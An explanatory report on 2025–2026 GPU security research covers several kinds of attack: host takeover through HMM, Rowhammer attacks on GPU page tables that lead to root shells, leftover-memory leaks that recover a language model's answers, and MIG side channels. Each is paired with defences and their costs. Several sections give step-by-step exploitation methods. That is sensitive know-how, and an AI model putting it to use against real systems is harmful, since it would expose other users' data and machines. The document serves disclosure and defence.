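All of these attacks stayed within GPU memory. GHOST-ATTACK, which Roh and colleagues presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, uses HMM to reach memory outside the GPU.

With HMM on, a GPU program causes a page fault when it uses an address missing from the card's page table. The driver checks whether the host process has memory at that address and, if so, moves the memory to the card and lets the GPU program continue. The driver treats the process's stack and libraries the same way as data the programmer meant to share.

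The attacker still has to find something worth overwriting. Linux puts each process's code, stack and heap at random addresses, a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), and a write to the wrong place would probably crash the process. But the CUDA runtime library undoes this defence. It always maps the region for communicating with the GPU at the same address. A fixed place in that region holds a pointer to the heap, where the library keeps a list of where each part of the process begins and ends. A GPU program can follow the pointer and read the list without guessing any addresses. Removing the fixed address would not be enough to restore the defence, because a program written for HMM usually also passes host addresses to the GPU as arguments.

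Roh and colleagues took control of the host process in two ways. In the first, the GPU program replaces a return address on the host's stack. While the GPU works, the host program usually waits inside a CUDA runtime function, and the GPU program can find that function's return address and change it so that the function returns to an address the attacker chose. In the second, the GPU program changes an entry in the table where the runtime keeps the addresses of functions in other libraries. NVIDIA leaves this table writable. The host then jumps to the attacker's chosen address the next time the runtime calls that function.

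An attacker who controls the process can do much more than one who controls only a GPU program. On a model server, the attacker could read other customers' requests, including ones that arrive after the GPU program has finished. The process can also send ioctls to the GPU driver, which the attacker could use to exploit a bug in the kernel driver.

### What the demonstrations assumed

Both demonstrations ran on a consumer RTX 4060 card with version 570 of the open driver and CUDA 12.8. For the first, Roh and colleagues modelled a flawed GPU program on a known PyTorch vulnerability and added it to PyTorch. The program copied input of any length into a 16-byte buffer next to a function pointer. The attacker's input contained GPU machine code and was long enough to overwrite the pointer with that code's address. The code then located the library table in the host process and changed it, which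 let the researchers run arbitrary commands on the machine.

The second demonstration concerned an attacker who supplies the whole GPU program, for instance through a web page. Chrome's WebGPU does not accept CUDA programs, so the researchers built a malicious one into Chrome that ran when the browser visited a particular page. The program took over Chrome's GPU process, which Chrome confines in a sandbox. The sandbox has to allow ioctls, and the researchers could send any they liked.

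These tests are good evidence that code on the GPU can take over its host process when HMM is on, but weaker evidence that an outsider can get such code onto the GPU. Users have reported illegal memory accesses in PyTorch's and NVIDIA's own GPU programs, but an attacker needs an error that also gives them enough control. The browser attack depends on a future interface that accepts general-purpose GPU programs.

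The danger is also much greater for a service that handles many customers' requests in one process than for a tenant who runs their own CUDA program in their own process. The tenant already controls the program, so they gain nothing from attacking it. The service's operator may not know that HMM is on by default.

### SHELL, and the simpler alternative

Roh and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA on 2 June 2025, together with a prototype defence called SHELL, which limits the GPU program to host memory that was meant to be shared with it.

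A modified compiler works out which host memory the GPU program needs. The program should only need the host addresses it receives at launch, so the compiler starts at each launch and traces each pointer back to its variable or buffer. It then moves this data into separate areas of memory, and the compiled program gives the driver a list of these areas. When the GPU program causes a page fault, a modified driver checks whether the address is in a listed area and refuses the request if it isn't.

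The separate areas are necessary because the driver moves memory in 64 KB blocks. If a private variable were in the same block as shared data, the GPU program would receive both.

SHELL blocked both demonstrated attacks, although the Chrome test again used a component the researchers had built themselves. It does not repair the flawed GPU program, and the attacker's code still runs on the card and can corrupt the data there. On an NVIDIA program that processes climate data, SHELL raised the running time from 3.11 to 3.14 seconds, or about 1%. Each page fault took 12.1% longer and each direct request for a shared memory region took 10.7% longer, but this program made only three such requests. There is no comparable figure for an AI model. Using SHELL requires recompiling the host program and installing a modified driver.

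For programs that don't use HMM, turning it off is easier and should have no drawbacks. Programs that rely on it would have to return to Unified Virtual Memory. Running the GPU work in a sandboxed child process helps less, because the attacker still gains control of the child and can send ioctls from it.

### Catching the error earlier

Three other research tools from 2026 address the original memory error or its effects on the GPU. CuSafe (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks memory accesses, Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard checks jumps, and CuFuzz looks for errors before deployment.

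| Tool | Method | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuSafe | Checks memory accesses while the program runs | Best coverage of the GPU checkers compared, on 33 test programs | 13% average slowdown, 0.3% more memory |
| WarpGuard | Checks returns and indirect jumps while the program runs | Stopped every tested attack at the jumps it protects | 800–928% more running time for the broad version |
| CuFuzz | Runs a CPU translation of the program on mutated input | 122 crashes and hangs in 14 benchmark programs | 12 hours of testing per program, nothing after release |

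*CuSafe* puts a tag in each pointer and stores each buffer's limits alongside the buffer. It works on ordinary NVIDIA cards, and Zhenkai Zhang and Yanan Guo worked on both it and the 2024 attack. The project page reports 100% accuracy and an overhead below 15% on the language model LLaMA 3 8B, which looks acceptable for a service with sensitive data. The accuracy figure comes from the developers' own tests, which Singh and colleagues describe as a small set covering a limited range of errors. *GPUArmor* (2026) proposes new hardware that would lower the average overhead of such checks to 8%, compared with nearly 36% for *cuCatch*, an NVIDIA software checker from 2023.

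WarpGuard checks where the program goes after a memory error rather than preventing the error. At a protected function call, it records the expected return address with a keyed code, which an attacker can't forge without the key. For each indirect jump, it keeps a list of permitted destinations. If an address doesn't match, WarpGuard stops the GPU program before the jump. In principle, this would have stopped the PyTorch demonstration at the corrupted function pointer. It would not have stopped the Chrome one, because WarpGuard assumes that the GPU program may have bugs but isn't malicious. An attacker can also swap one permitted destination for another, and 45 of the jump entries that Santos-Grueiro examined had more than one permitted destination.

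Almost all of WarpGuard's overhead comes from the framework that inserts the checks into a running program, and this version is currently too slow for most services. A second version avoids the framework by patching the compiled code in advance, but its coverage is still too limited. The patches cover only one generation of GPU, and the tool found jumps it could protect in 17 of 59 compiled files. Each patch also needs review.

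Fuzzing works poorly on a GPU because it relies on crashes to reveal errors. CuFuzz therefore translates the GPU program into CPU code, where existing tools can detect a bad access. Running every thread this way would be very slow, but often four are enough. Suppose that thread *i* of block *j* uses element *Mi* + *Nj* + *C* of a buffer, where *M*, *N* and *C* are the same for all threads. This expression is largest and smallest at the extremes of *i* and *j*. So if any thread accesses memory outside the buffer, the first or last thread of the first or last block does too, and CuFuzz needs to run only those four. This isn't guaranteed if a condition makes some threads skip the access, so CuFuzz then works inwards from the outer blocks until it has covered the code. Running fewer threads made testing 32 times faster on average.

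Singh and colleagues call all 122 bugs that CuFuzz found security vulnerabilities, which is generous. Only 15 were crashes in GPU code, while 40 were crashes in host code and 67 were hangs. Many of the crashes came from malformed input files, and one bug was in CuFuzz itself. The tested programs were standard benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how many errors are in the GPU code of AI services. In *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz*, Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis (2026) use a separate NVIDIA tool called cuFuzz to look for memory errors and data races.

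### Rigging a vote among threads

An attacker may be able to change a program's decision without redirecting its execution. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32 called warps, and a program can combine the results from a warp's threads into one decision. For example, each thread checks one record, and the program accepts the batch only if every check passes. Some programs keep a list in memory of which threads to count. If an attacker removes the thread with the bad record from that list, the program accepts the batch. WarpGuard's checks don't detect this because every jump still goes where it should and the altered list is valid.

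In *Gerrymandering the Warp*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built 102 test cases of this kind. Some changed which threads counted, while others changed what a thread contributed, which thread represented the group, or data that the program had already checked. All 102 led to a wrong result. Compute Sanitizer reported nothing in 21 runs covering seven of the cases. In one test, modelled on a service that decides which search results to admit, 12 of 16 invalid requests were accepted.

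A memory error is one way to change the list, and an overflow did so in all 55 runs where this was attempted. But a program may also take the list from a user's request, or keep using an old list after the data has changed. A memory checker would not help in either case, because no thread accesses memory outside its buffer.

The perfect score shows that the attack works on programs built to be vulnerable to it, but doesn't measure how many real programs are vulnerable. Santos-Grueiro also searched eight public CUDA repositories and found 264 places worth reviewing. In a manual review of 100 of them, 45 matched the pattern, though a match is not necessarily a vulnerability. One find led to a third-party project where a value supplied through the public interface produced a wrong result. Disclosure of that problem is still under way.

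The proposed defence recomputes, at the moment of the vote, which threads should count and what they may contribute. This protected all 102 cases. It adds almost no running time when the rule is simple, such as "every thread whose number is below the number of records", but can more than triple the running time when the program has to repeat a slow check of the data. The programmer also has to state the rule for each vote, because no tool can infer from the code alone which threads should count.

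## Can flipped bits in GPU memory be used to take over the host?

Flipped bits can be used to take over the host on several of NVIDIA's workstation cards. The technique, Rowhammer, exploits a weakness in the memory chips, so it doesn't need a bug in a GPU program. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read any part of a row, the chip activates the whole row, which makes cells in neighbouring rows lose a little charge. This is normally harmless because the chip restores the charge in every row every 32 milliseconds. But a program that activates a row thousands of times within that period can drain a nearby cell until its bit flips. The program does this without writing to the damaged row, which it may not have permission to access.

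Researchers have used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for more than a decade, and manufacturers have built a defence into the chips. The chip samples the rows a program activates and refreshes the neighbours of suspicious ones early. Attackers evade this by also activating many decoy rows, so that the chip refreshes the decoys' neighbours instead.

Random bit flips in data are a reliability problem, but a flip in a page table can also break the separation between programs. The GPU's page tables are in its own memory, and under some conditions NVIDIA's driver puts them next to ordinary programs' data. One flipped bit in an entry's page number can make the entry point to a different page, and the GPU then uses the altered entry as if the driver had written it.

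### From damaged models to corrupted page tables

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer flips on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. It found only eight flips, in four banks (sections of a memory chip, each with its own set of rows), but they were enough to damage another user's model on a shared card. In the example on the project's website, a single flip cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025).

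Three groups then attacked page tables, and all presented their work at the same conference in May 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues first found a way to cause many more flips. They hammered the rows on both sides of the target during the last fifth of each refresh interval, when the chip's defence rarely takes samples. On one A6000, this caused 379 flips in four banks, compared with 11 using GPUHammer's code. They found flips in 16 of the 17 A6000s they tested, but in none of the eight newer RTX 6000 Ada cards.

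*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, flips a bit in a page directory entry, whereas GDDRHammer and GPUBreach flip one in a page table entry. A directory entry points to a page table, whose entries point to pages of memory. The flip makes the directory entry point to a fake page table that the attacker has written. The attack also works on the RTX 3060, an ordinary desktop card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports totals of 1,171 flips on that card and 202 on an A6000.

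| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips found | IOMMU | Effect shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 8 in four banks | Not involved | Ruined a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer | 16 of 17 A6000s | 233 to 4,051 per GB, depending on the card | Off | Access to all GPU and host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, A6000 | 1,171 and 202 | Off | Access to all GPU and host memory, root shell |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 34 in six banks | On | Access to all GPU memory, root shell |

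All four attacks required error-correcting memory to be off.

Sources differ on what GDDRHammer can reach. Hu and colleagues claim that it can read and write all of the host's memory. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, makes the same claim for both attacks but lists a disabled IOMMU as a requirement only for GeForge. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) states that both attacks gained their privileges with the IOMMU off.

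These accounts are compatible. Both attacks change the flag in a GPU page table entry that marks whether a page belongs to the card or the host. They then use the GPU to read or write host memory, but that step does not bypass an IOMMU. When the IOMMU is off, as it often is by default on Ubuntu, the GPU can reach all host memory. Hu and colleagues' claim is therefore right for many machines in their default state, but not for a machine with the IOMMU on.

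### How GPUBreach gets control of its own page tables

GPUBreach starts from an ordinary local program that is allowed to run code on the GPU. Lin and colleagues used their modified driver to see where page tables are placed. The driver groups page tables in 2 MB regions and places the first region 64 to 128 MB away from user data, too far for Rowhammer to flip bits in it. Once that region is full, the driver takes the next one from the same pool as user data, so the attacker begins by filling the first region.

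With normal settings, a program could not fill a region with page tables. The driver normally uses 2 MB pages, each of which needs only 16 bytes of page table, so filling a region would take 256 GB of data, and the A6000 has only 48 GB of memory. But under Unified Virtual Memory, requests of certain sizes make the driver use 4 KB pages, which need far more page table space for the same amount of data. The program can then fill a region with about 1 GB of data.

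The program also has to detect when the driver creates a new region, which the driver doesn't report. Lin and colleagues found a way to do this using timing. When the card's memory is almost full, the driver can still fit in a small piece of new data. But if it also needs space for page tables, it first has to move an old page out to the host, and the program can measure the delay.

The attack then has four steps:

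1. The attacker hammers their own memory in advance to find cells that flip. On the A6000, 21 hours of work on six banks gave 34 flips, nine of which were in a position that would change a page number usefully.
2. The program releases the memory that contains one of these cells just as the driver needs a new region, so the driver puts page tables there.
3. The program hammers neighbouring rows, which it still owns, and the flip makes one entry point to another page. If that page doesn't belong to the program, it rearranges its data and tries again. This step worked in 44% of attempts.
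4. The program releases the page that the altered entry now points to, again at the right moment, and the driver puts page tables there too.

The program now has an address through which it can read and write its own page table, so it can give itself access to any page in the GPU's memory, including pages of other users' processes. This took 17 seconds on average after the preparation in step 1.

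### Stolen keys and a sabotaged library

Lin and colleagues used this access to steal private keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A key stayed in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and copying the whole memory takes more than ten seconds, so the attacking program had to know where to look. It filled free memory with a pattern, let the victim run once, and searched for pages that the system had since cleared to zero, which left about 100 candidates. It then watched the amount of free memory to learn when the victim was working, and quickly copied the candidate pages. It recovered the full key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, so a program that makes thousands of exchanges would have some of its keys stolen.

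The other demonstration changed the code of cuBLAS, a library that PyTorch uses. The copy that Lin and colleagues examined had 5,436 branch instructions, where the program may jump to another place. They first changed branches at random, but 1,000 attempts achieved nothing. They then narrowed the search by disabling whole pages of code, then single GPU programs, and finally single branches. In less than two hours they found one branch whose removal cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among the 1,000 possible classes.

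Checks on a model's weights would not detect this change, because the weights are intact. The running time changed by less than 7%. But the sabotage is less stealthy than Lin and colleagues suggest. Anyone who uses a classifier that is always wrong will soon notice, though they would struggle to find the cause. The conference's reviewers called both demonstrations "not particularly impactful", arguing that full access to GPU memory already implies them.

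### Root access with the IOMMU on

Even with the IOMMU on, a compromised GPU can reach the host memory it uses to exchange messages with the driver. Part of this memory is a queue for messages from the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs the card's trusted firmware. Only the GSP should write to this queue, but the attacker's GPU program now can too.

A message in the queue may occupy several slots, and the first slot records how many. The driver copies the message into a private buffer with room for 16 slots, without checking that number. If the attacker raises it, the copy runs past the end of the buffer and overwrites a structure that contains pointers. The driver later uses one of these pointers to record how far it has read, so the attacker can make it write four bytes anywhere in kernel memory, which is enough to change the program's user ID to root's.

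This is an out-of-bounds write much like the one in AMD's event code, except that the bad value comes from the card rather than an ioctl. The attacker has to win a race against the GSP, which keeps adding its own messages, and has to know some kernel addresses. Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker got these from a separate leak. The GPU needs a reset afterwards, but the operating system keeps running.

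Fixing this one copy would not be enough. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where the driver uses values from the GPU without checking them. Some of these places have a check in the source code, but it is meant for debugging, so NVIDIA leaves it out of the released driver.

The driver's trust in these buffers is a problem even without Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues simulated the flip on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, where they had found no real flips, and the host part of the attack still worked. It also worked on driver versions from 545 to 580. Any other flaw that gave an attacker control of the GPU's page tables would lead to root in the same way. When the group reported the attack in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

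### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

That notice, from July 2025, recommended error-correcting code (ECC) memory as the main defence. With ECC on, the A6000 stores one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like one, in which case the card "corrects" a fourth bit and continues with wrong data. The early attacks produced so few flips that ECC stopped them all.

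GPUThor, which the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach published in August 2026, produces far more bit flips. Earlier attacks activated the decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the target, which wasted most of the effort. GPUThor accesses the rows next to the target more often, and spreads these requests over several warps (groups of threads) so that the GPU carries out each one. The GPU would merge repeated requests for a row if they came from the same warp. The group also found that the chip's defence acts only about once in 72 refresh intervals, which allows a longer and more intense pattern.

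| Card | Flips per GB | Privilege escalation with GPUHammer's pattern | Privilege escalation with GPUThor | Tested with ECC on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 21.9 hours | 1.1 minutes | Yes |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 6.9 minutes | 0.6 minutes | No |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4.1 hours | 1.2 minutes | No |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 6.9 hours | 1.2 minutes | No |

The flip counts and times are for cards with ECC off, and the times include the search for a usable flip. The widely reported 23,500-fold increase comes from comparing GPUThor on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on an A6000. When Lin and colleagues ran both patterns on the same cards, the increase was between 143-fold and 2,602-fold. Even with a 143-fold increase, what had been the slowest part of the attack is no longer an obstacle.

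With ECC on, Lin and colleagues demonstrated a root shell from GPUThor on only one of four cards, the A6000. They had rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on. Press reports disagree about what GPUThor can do with ECC on, and The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that it gives a root shell on all four cards.

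Root access is still possible with ECC on. In four banks of the A6000, the group found 94 double errors and one triple error. ECC did not detect the triple error, so the program kept running and could use GPUBreach's method to become root, even with the IOMMU on.

Double errors are more common but harder to use. The card detects them, and the driver then stops every program on the GPU, but this can take 10 milliseconds. Until then, a corrupted page table entry still works. Of the 94 double errors, 26 were in a usable position. GPUBreach's route through the message queue is hard to complete within 10 milliseconds, so this version of the attack needs the IOMMU to be off. The program can then become root by overwriting its user ID directly in host memory, which takes under a millisecond, and it remains root after the GPU crashes. Here too the group assumed that the attacker already knew the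 necessary kernel address from some other source.

Both versions need about four days of preparation, because the attacker has to find the weak bits one at a time without setting off a detectable error. The final attack takes under two minutes. Both versions also assume that nobody else is using the card, because the attacker has to predict where a corrupted entry will point. Kaspersky's Enoch Root (2026), in *GPUThor*, calls the attack "partially effective". That is fair for the results with ECC on, which come from one card and, for machines with the IOMMU on, from a single triple error. The phrase understates the threat to a card with ECC off, where an attacker needs about a minute.

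Crashing a card is much easier than taking it over. The A6000 had about one double error an hour under attack, and each one stopped all users' work until someone reset the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that a cloud server that takes 18 minutes to recover would be down for about five and a half hours a day. The card replaces each damaged row with a spare, but has only eight spares per bank. After the ninth double error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach, the card reported itself eligible for replacement. A dishonest owner could use this to get a new card under warranty.

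### NVIDIA's advice, and the cards without flips

The group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026 and, according to CyberInsider (2026), kept it secret until NVIDIA published new guidance in August. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that supports research computing, NVIDIA did not assign a CVE number, so scanners that look for CVEs will not flag an exposed card. OffSeq's *New GPUThor attack defeats NVIDIA ECC protection for root access* lists NVIDIA's recommendations: turn on ECC and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors, and restrict untrusted workloads.

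ECC is still worth having. When it is used with the IOMMU, the only demonstrated way to get root is through the rare triple errors. ECC also lengthens the attack from about a minute to several days, though it uses 6.25% of the card's memory and slows the card by up to 10%. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

Monitoring should work during those days of preparation, because hammering causes many single-bit errors that the card corrects and counts. But the counter largely stops counting after a few thousand errors, so an operator has to watch for the initial rise. An attacker can also read the counter without special privileges and use it to find weak bits. The advice to restrict untrusted workloads doesn't much help companies whose business is running such workloads.

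GPUThor found no flips on the A10, L4, L40, A30, RTX 4090, laptop RTX 3080 or the Ada workstation cards. These include cards with GDDR6X and with HBM2, a type of stacked memory, as well as newer cards with GDDR6. The A10 and laptop RTX 3080 are from the same Ampere generation as the four vulnerable cards, so generation alone does not determine whether a card is at risk. The tests covered 1 GB per card and used patterns developed for other chips, so a different pattern might still cause flips.

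Nobody has shown the attack on the A100 or H100, NVIDIA's larger data-centre GPUs. According to GDDRHammer and GeForge, error correction inside these GPUs' memory chips probably hides single flips. It might not hide several flips close together. For now, the demonstrated danger is to workstations and cheaper rented GPUs.

### Changes to the driver that would stop the attack

NVIDIA can't repair memory chips it has already sold, but it could change the driver to make bit flips less useful to an attacker. The most direct change would be to keep page tables permanently away from user data. An attacker could still flip bits in their own data, and perhaps in another user's, but would control no rows next to a page table. Placing page tables at random would make the attack harder without ruling it out.

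Turning off Unified Virtual Memory would stop GPUBreach, which needs it to obtain small pages. It might not stop GDDRHammer, because Hu and colleagues found a way to place page tables next to user data using CUDA's ordinary allocation function. If small pages were forbidden, GPUBreach would need 16 to 256 times as much memory, more than most cards have, but some accesses between the processor and the GPU could become up to 256 times slower.

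To protect the host, the driver would have to treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted, copying each value to private memory and checking it before use. This would block GPUBreach's route to root, but other users' data on the card would remain exposed. It also wouldn't protect a machine with the IOMMU off, because a compromised GPU can then write to kernel memory without involving the driver.

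## Can one user read what another left in GPU memory?

One user can sometimes read another's leftover data, because releasing GPU memory does not erase it. The data stays in the memory chips until something overwrites it. Page tables keep other programs out while the first program owns the memory, but the next owner gets a page table entry for the same memory and can read whatever is still there. Unlike GPUBreach, this attack doesn't require corrupting a page table, because the system has given the attacker the memory.

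Operating systems have long prevented this in a computer's main memory by ensuring that a process finds only zeros if it reads new memory before writing to it. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) pointed out that GPUs, which managed their own memory, did not guarantee this. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) had already recovered 64 KB of another process's data on an NVIDIA GPU. The spying process requested so many registers that some spilled into the GPU's main memory, where the other process had stored its data.

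### Which layer does the clearing

A GPU program leaves data in main GPU memory, in registers, which hold each thread's working values, and in the small, fast memory that a block of threads shares. NVIDIA calls this block memory "shared memory", but OpenCL, a programming standard that many GPU makers support, calls it "local memory". Most researchers who study leftover data use OpenCL's term, although "local memory" means something different in CUDA.

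The kernel driver allocates main GPU memory, so it can also clear that memory. Registers and local memory are harder for the driver to clear because the card assigns them each time a GPU program starts, often without any call to the driver. Phoronix's *AMD Implementing Process Isolation Support For Their GPU/Accelerator Driver* describes how the firmware on AMD's cards runs a small GPU program called a "cleaner shader" between processes to overwrite registers and local memory. The kernel driver supplies this shader and can also trigger it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *AMDGPU Process Isolation*.

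Application developers could instead make each GPU program overwrite its local memory before it ends. But a compiler may delete those writes, since nothing later in the program reads them, and much of the code is in libraries the developers did not write.

### LeftoverLocals

The best-known leak of this kind is CVE-2023-4969, which the US security company Trail of Bits announced in *LeftoverLocals* on 16 January 2024. It affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. The company's researchers tested for it with one program that filled local memory with a known value and another that read local memory without writing to it first. On an affected GPU, the second program read the value left by the first, even when the two ran in separate containers.

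NVIDIA and Intel GPUs returned only zeros. In the paper version, Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024) suggest that NVIDIA may have learned from the earlier research on its cards.

They then used the leak to read a language model's answers. The victim ran an open model with seven billion parameters in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. That card has 5.5 MB of local memory, and the spying program could copy all of it each time it ran. Over the model's 33 layers, this came to 181 MB for each query. The attack had two stages:

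1. The spy identified the model. Libraries multiply large matrices in pieces and keep the current pieces in local memory, so the spy could collect about 80 MB of the model's weights per query. Sorensen and Khlaaf assumed that this was enough to recognise a public model, which the attacker could then download.
2. The spy watched for the last layer, which multiplies 128 MB of weights by an input of only 4 KB. The whole input fits in local memory. The spy copied it, multiplied it by the downloaded weights and obtained the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the victim.

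The recovered text had some errors. The spy repeated a token if it copied the same input twice and missed one if it ran too late. Sometimes the spy produced a related word, such as "Facebook" in an answer that named Google and Amazon. Sorensen and Khlaaf judged the text more than good enough for a reader to follow the answer, but gave no error rate.

The researchers had also changed the victim's software. llama.cpp's code for the last step kept partial results in local memory rather than the input, so they replaced it with a more typical optimised version. They expected that an attacker could recover the input from the partial results with more algebra, but did not show this. The experiment is therefore conclusive evidence of the leak, but slightly weaker evidence about llama.cpp as people used it.

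The spy also has to run on the same GPU at the same time as the victim. Sorensen and Khlaaf observed the leak on Linux servers with several users and on desktop computers, but thought cloud companies were unlikely to share GPUs this way. An attacker could not exploit the leak through a web page, because WebGPU clears local memory before a program can read it.

### The fixes, and AMD's optional mode

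SC Media reported that many devices had no fix when the flaw became public. Imagination had released one in December 2023, and Qualcomm had new firmware for some devices. Apple confirmed fixes in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 still leaked when the researchers retested it six days before the announcement.

AMD took longer. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes the company's response, a new operating mode that stops processes from running on the GPU in parallel and clears leftover data between them. Both parts are necessary. Some AMD graphics drivers already wiped local memory with a separate GPU program after each job, but Sorensen and Khlaaf noticed that a spy's program could be queued ahead of the wipe. And if two processes run in parallel, the GPU can't clear the data from one before the other starts.

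The mode is off by default. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an administrator has to turn it on, and can do so separately for each partition on GPUs that support partitions. The administrator can also run the cleaner shader by hand, for example when a user logs out.

AMD began releasing drivers with the mode in May 2024, starting with the MI300X, a data-centre GPU. In July 2025, a year and a half after the announcement, owners of Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 cards on Windows were still waiting for a driver that AMD planned for October. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) listed the firmware fix as deferred for every release from 14.04 to 24.10.

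*Whispering Pixels* (2024) found a similar leak through registers, and AMD's response is the same mode. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* rates the flaw, CVE-2024-21969, as medium severity.

Administrators who want protection from leftover data need to check how the mode is configured, because in May 2025 AMD added a Linux kernel option that stops processes from using the GPU at the same time but skips the cleaner shader. With that setting, a program can still read what the previous one left behind.

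### Two ways to ask for memory, only one of them clean

LeftoverLocals concerned the small memories on the chip. In May 2026 Linux developers published CVE-2026-46229, a similar flaw in how AMD's driver handled main GPU memory. Programs can request this memory through GEM, Linux's buffer manager, or through KFD, which ROCm programs use. Only GEM requests included an instruction to clear the memory first, so AI software on ROCm received it uncleared.

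The cause went back to 2019, when KFD stopped clearing memory when a program requested it and began clearing it when the program released it. Kuehling (2019) explained in the patch that made this change, *drm/amdgpu*, that clearing memory on request carried "a significant performance penalty". It also missed memory that the system reused in some other way.

Wiping memory on release protects a program's own data, but the memory a program receives may still hold data from a previous use that wasn't wiped. The driver does not wipe the memory it uses for itself, an AMD developer said on a Linux mailing list in 2025. That probably explains the data found in users' buffers, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-46229* (2026) identifies as remnants of page tables. These remnants contain physical addresses, which would be more useful for preparing another attack than for reading a neighbour's prompts.

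Leftover data also caused crashes. RCCL, AMD's library for communication between GPUs, sets up a connection using a few fields in GPU memory that must start at zero. If those fields contained old data, the two GPUs could not complete the setup and the program crashed. A training job on several GPUs could therefore fail without any attacker.

Mondoo lists a severity score of 5.5 for the flaw. That score is based only on the crashes, with the loss of confidentiality rated as none, even though the patch's title gives "stale data exposure" as the reason for the change. An operator who uses these scores to find data leaks would miss this one.

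The fix restores clearing when memory is requested and keeps the wipe on release. It is in Linux 6.6.140, 6.12.90, 6.18.32, 7.0.9 and 7.1. Until then, every version from 5.4 onwards had the flaw, a span of more than six years.

Leftover data can also cause errors in the driver itself. TuxCare's *CVE-2026-53374* concerns a table of addresses that AMD's driver created without clearing. Old bytes in the table could look like valid entries, which might lead the GPU to use a wrong address.

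### What clearing costs

Developers have repeatedly tried to reduce the work of clearing GPU memory, and their shortcuts have caused some of the leaks. Paneer Selvam (2024) let AMD's driver mark blocks of memory that were already clear, so that it would not clear them twice. Vock (2025) reported that the driver left the mark in place after giving a block to a program. After the program wrote data to the block, the driver could still treat the block as clear, skip the wipe and give it to another application with the data still in it.

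Paneer Selvam replied that the normal release routine ignores the mark and always wipes the memory, so the error should matter only where the driver skips that routine. The two agreed that the mark could be wrong but disagreed about how often data would leak. Another AMD developer recalled suggesting a design that would have avoided the problem, but apparently nobody had implemented it.

The time needed to clear GPU memory depends heavily on the method. When Deucher (2024) made the driver clear all memory requested through GEM, he accepted that each request would take longer. Another developer pointed out in the same discussion that the card's copy engine, which the driver used to clear the memory, can take up to 33 times as long as a GPU program that does the same work.

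AMD expects most of the slowdown in its optional mode to come from running processes one at a time, not from clearing local memory and registers. It expects the slowdown to grow with the number of processes that would otherwise have run together, but gives no figures. The mode causes little slowdown for a company that rents out whole GPUs, which could also just run the cleaner shader between customers. The slowdown is greatest for companies that put many small jobs from different customers on one GPU, but they also most need the protection. NVIDIA's and Intel's GPUs returned zeros in the LeftoverLocals tests without any special setting, which suggests that GPUs can clear local memory by default without an unacceptable slowdown.

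### Watching a neighbour without reading its memory

Clearing memory does not stop side-channel attacks, in which a spy infers information about the victim's data from timing or competition for shared hardware, without reading the data itself. *SparLeak* (2026), for example, targets language models that use sparse attention, which look up only selected parts of the stored text for each new word. The selection depends on the text, so a spy on the same unpartitioned GPU can observe effects of these lookups and try to infer what the user asked and what the model answered.

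Partitioning a card with NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature should make such spying harder, but Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that all MIG partitions on the GH200 share the GPU's access counters. The GH200 joins an Arm processor and a GPU so closely that the GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory, and the counters record how often it does so. After 256 accesses to one region, the driver moves the page in use to the GPU's own memory, where access is faster. If the tenants are in containers, they share the driver too.

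The spy needs only ordinary rights in its own partition. It accesses a page 256 times and then counts how many more accesses it can make before the page moves. The count is usually 20 to 30, but it rises when a neighbour's requests keep the driver busy. Over 48 seconds, these delays form a pattern that depends on what the neighbour is running. A classifier used such recordings to identify which of 20 language models the neighbour was running with up to 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one provider's machine and tested it on another's, which had a different driver version, it was right 72% of the time.

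In a separate test, they estimated the total number of tokens in a request's prompt and answer, and were off by 4.6 tokens on average. The test used 20 prompts on one small model that handled one request at a time.

A commercial service would be a harder target. The recordings included the victim's program starting up, and the classifier in the test across providers relied on the burst of activity as the model loaded. A server that had loaded its model before the recording began and was answering many customers at once would not produce that burst. The spy also only had to choose among 20 known models.

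NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The first reason is fair, since nobody recovered any text, but a customer may still want to keep secret which model it runs, and MIG is supposed to separate tenants completely. The second reason is irrelevant because, as the researchers object, the attack works through the counters and the driver and doesn't need a shared NVLink.

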